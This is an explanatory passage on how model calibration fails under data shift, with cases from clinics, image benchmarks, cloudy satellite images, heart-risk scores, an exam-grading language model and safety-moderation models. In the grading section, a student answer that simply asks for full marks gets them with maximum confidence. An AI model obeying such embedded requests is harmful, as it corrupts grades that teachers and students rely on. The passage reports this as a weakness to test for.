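Calibration can also fail because the cases themselves change. One simple cause is a change in how common a class is. Suppose a model is calibrated in a clinic where 30% of patients have a disease, and a second clinic, where only 10% have it, starts using the model. If sick patients look the same in both clinics, and so do healthy ones, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds in the second clinic:

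$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.3/0.7} = 4 \times 0.26 = 1.04$$

A stated risk of 80% therefore means a true risk of only 51%. The second clinic can correct this if it knows how common the disease is among its patients.

A change in the mix of inputs is harder to correct. One can give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers, notes that this works only if the class probabilities for any given input have stayed the same and the old data cover the new kinds of input.

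Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of methods on altered data. They altered test images in 16 ways, such as by adding blur, each at five levels of intensity. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the inputs with random values. The table gives the ECE across all the altered versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

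| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling fitted on unaltered data still helped on the images, but it helped less as the changes became more severe. It made calibration worse on the advertisements. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best on the images but did not improve ECE on the advertisements.

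More recent networks also lose their calibration when clouds obscure the images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They trained a softmax classifier on each encoder's output, fitted a temperature on 400 clean images, and then added simulated clouds. At the third of five cloud levels, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.400, and it was still 0.403 with temperature scaling. The networks pretrained on ordinary photographs reached an ECE of 0.241.

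The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). Replacing the softmax classifier with a Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Sending uncertain images to a person didn't solve the problem either. When Lehmann and colleagues set aside the least confident 10% of images, accuracy improved on clean images, but this gain fell to zero as the clouds thickened. Part of the decline was unavoidable, because at an accuracy of 0.34, even if every image removed were misclassified, accuracy would rise only to 0.38.

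But the confidences also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The average score for this ranking, where 0 is ideal, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud. A random ranking would score about 0.15 on the clean images and 0.37 on the cloudy ones, as roughly estimated from the mean accuracies. The confidences therefore still helped identify errors, but much less than on clean images.

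The clouds were simulated, and Lehmann and colleagues never retrained the encoders, so other systems may hold up better. The problem also extends beyond images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that existing recalibration methods for networks that classify linked items also fail when the new data differ from the data used to fit them.

### A heart-risk score that flagged too many people

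In medicine, poor calibration can change who gets treated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two scores that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers had tested both on two million patients in the United Kingdom.

The risk scores QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham were almost equally good at ranking patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, where the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease has a higher score than one who doesn't. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated the risk.

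Doctors traditionally considered treatment at a risk of 20%. At this threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Using NICE Framingham would therefore mean treating many more men whose true risk is below 20%. These figures don't measure the harm or benefit that followed.

A second case shows that the direction of the error can be hard to predict. Researchers developed a model for blocked coronary arteries on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, where 31% had the condition, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. Van Calster and colleagues report that the model's risk estimates in Innsbruck were too high on average and too extreme, although the higher prevalence there might have led one to expect underestimates. Refitting the model on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

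A hospital that adopts such a model therefore needs to check it on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The check needs repeating because patients and treatments change. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, the established American surgical scores are re-estimated periodically, while studies of machine-learning models often don't report calibration.

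### A language model that grades exams

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that uses a language model's confidence to decide which exam answers a teacher should grade. The classes are the possible marks for a question. The model computes a score for each mark, and a softmax with a fitted temperature turns the scores into probabilities. The system accepts the mark if the confidence is at least 0.50 and otherwise sends the answer to the teacher.

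The system was tested on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. The model's mark was off by two or more points on 12 of them. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Accepted marks that match the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

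At the chosen threshold, the teacher would regrade 29 answers (16%) and catch 9 of the 12 large errors. A random 29 answers would contain only about two, so the confidence was clearly useful. But with so few large errors in the test, the true share the system catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

The model also saved the teacher less marking in this test than the 16% suggests. The exam had 976 answers, and the researchers used 796 of them, already marked by a teacher, to adapt the model and fit its temperature. The model would have marked only 151 answers, about 15% of the exam, without the teacher. That share should be higher for a larger exam or one that reuses questions.

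Reusing a temperature fitted on earlier editions of the course didn't save this work, because it left the model overconfident on the new exam. Raikote, Randl and colleagues found in *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), an earlier version of the system, that uncorrected confidences were of little use, because the model's confidence was close to 0.99 even when its mark was wrong.

Students can also exploit such a system. When an answer simply asked for full marks, a version of the model that had been adapted too little to the course awarded them with maximum confidence. A confidence threshold can't catch an error like this, and an ordinary calibration test wouldn't reveal it unless it included such answers.

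### Is a good ranking enough?

Some decisions don't require calibrated probabilities. If a platform has enough moderators to check half of all posts, it only needs to know which half is riskier. The table shows how three language models in *Safety-Flag* would do if people reviewed the half of the items with the lowest confidence.

| Model | ECE | Harmful items missed | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the confident half |
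|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 54% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 8% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 10% | 26% | 12% |

Choosing a moderator by lowest ECE would select OLMo, the worst of the three models. OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items, and its confidence scores are the least useful for finding its errors. Mistral has the highest ECE, but review cuts its error rate by more than half.

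Even within one model, the better-calibrated of two confidence measures can be worse at identifying errors. *Safety-Flag* compared the probability of the model's answer with a confidence score from 1 to 10 that the model wrote when asked. The written score had the lower ECE for all six general-purpose models, but the probability was better at ranking their errors.

Recalibration also does little to improve ranking or the final decisions, so there is little reason to recalibrate if only those matter. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests on 21 classifiers, the largest average gain in accuracy from any recalibration method was 0.008%, and the largest gain in AUC was 0.062%.

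However, a good ranking isn't enough when the decision depends on the size of the risk. A platform with a fixed number of reviewers can use the ranking to choose which posts they check, but it needs to know the error rate on the rest to decide whether to hire more. Two patients with the same risk may also reasonably want different thresholds for treatment because one minds the side effects more, and neither can learn from a ranking alone whether the risk is above their threshold.

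Choosing a threshold directly on labelled cases often avoids the need for probabilities. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) recommends setting the threshold to suit the spread of each model's confidences. For a single decision where the harm from each kind of error is fixed, this can work as well as recalibrating the whole model. But someone must still measure how often the model is right near the threshold, and measure again when the data change. For example, doctors could have raised the threshold for NICE Framingham until it selected about as many men as QRISK2, but only after a study had shown that its predictions of 20% risk were too high.
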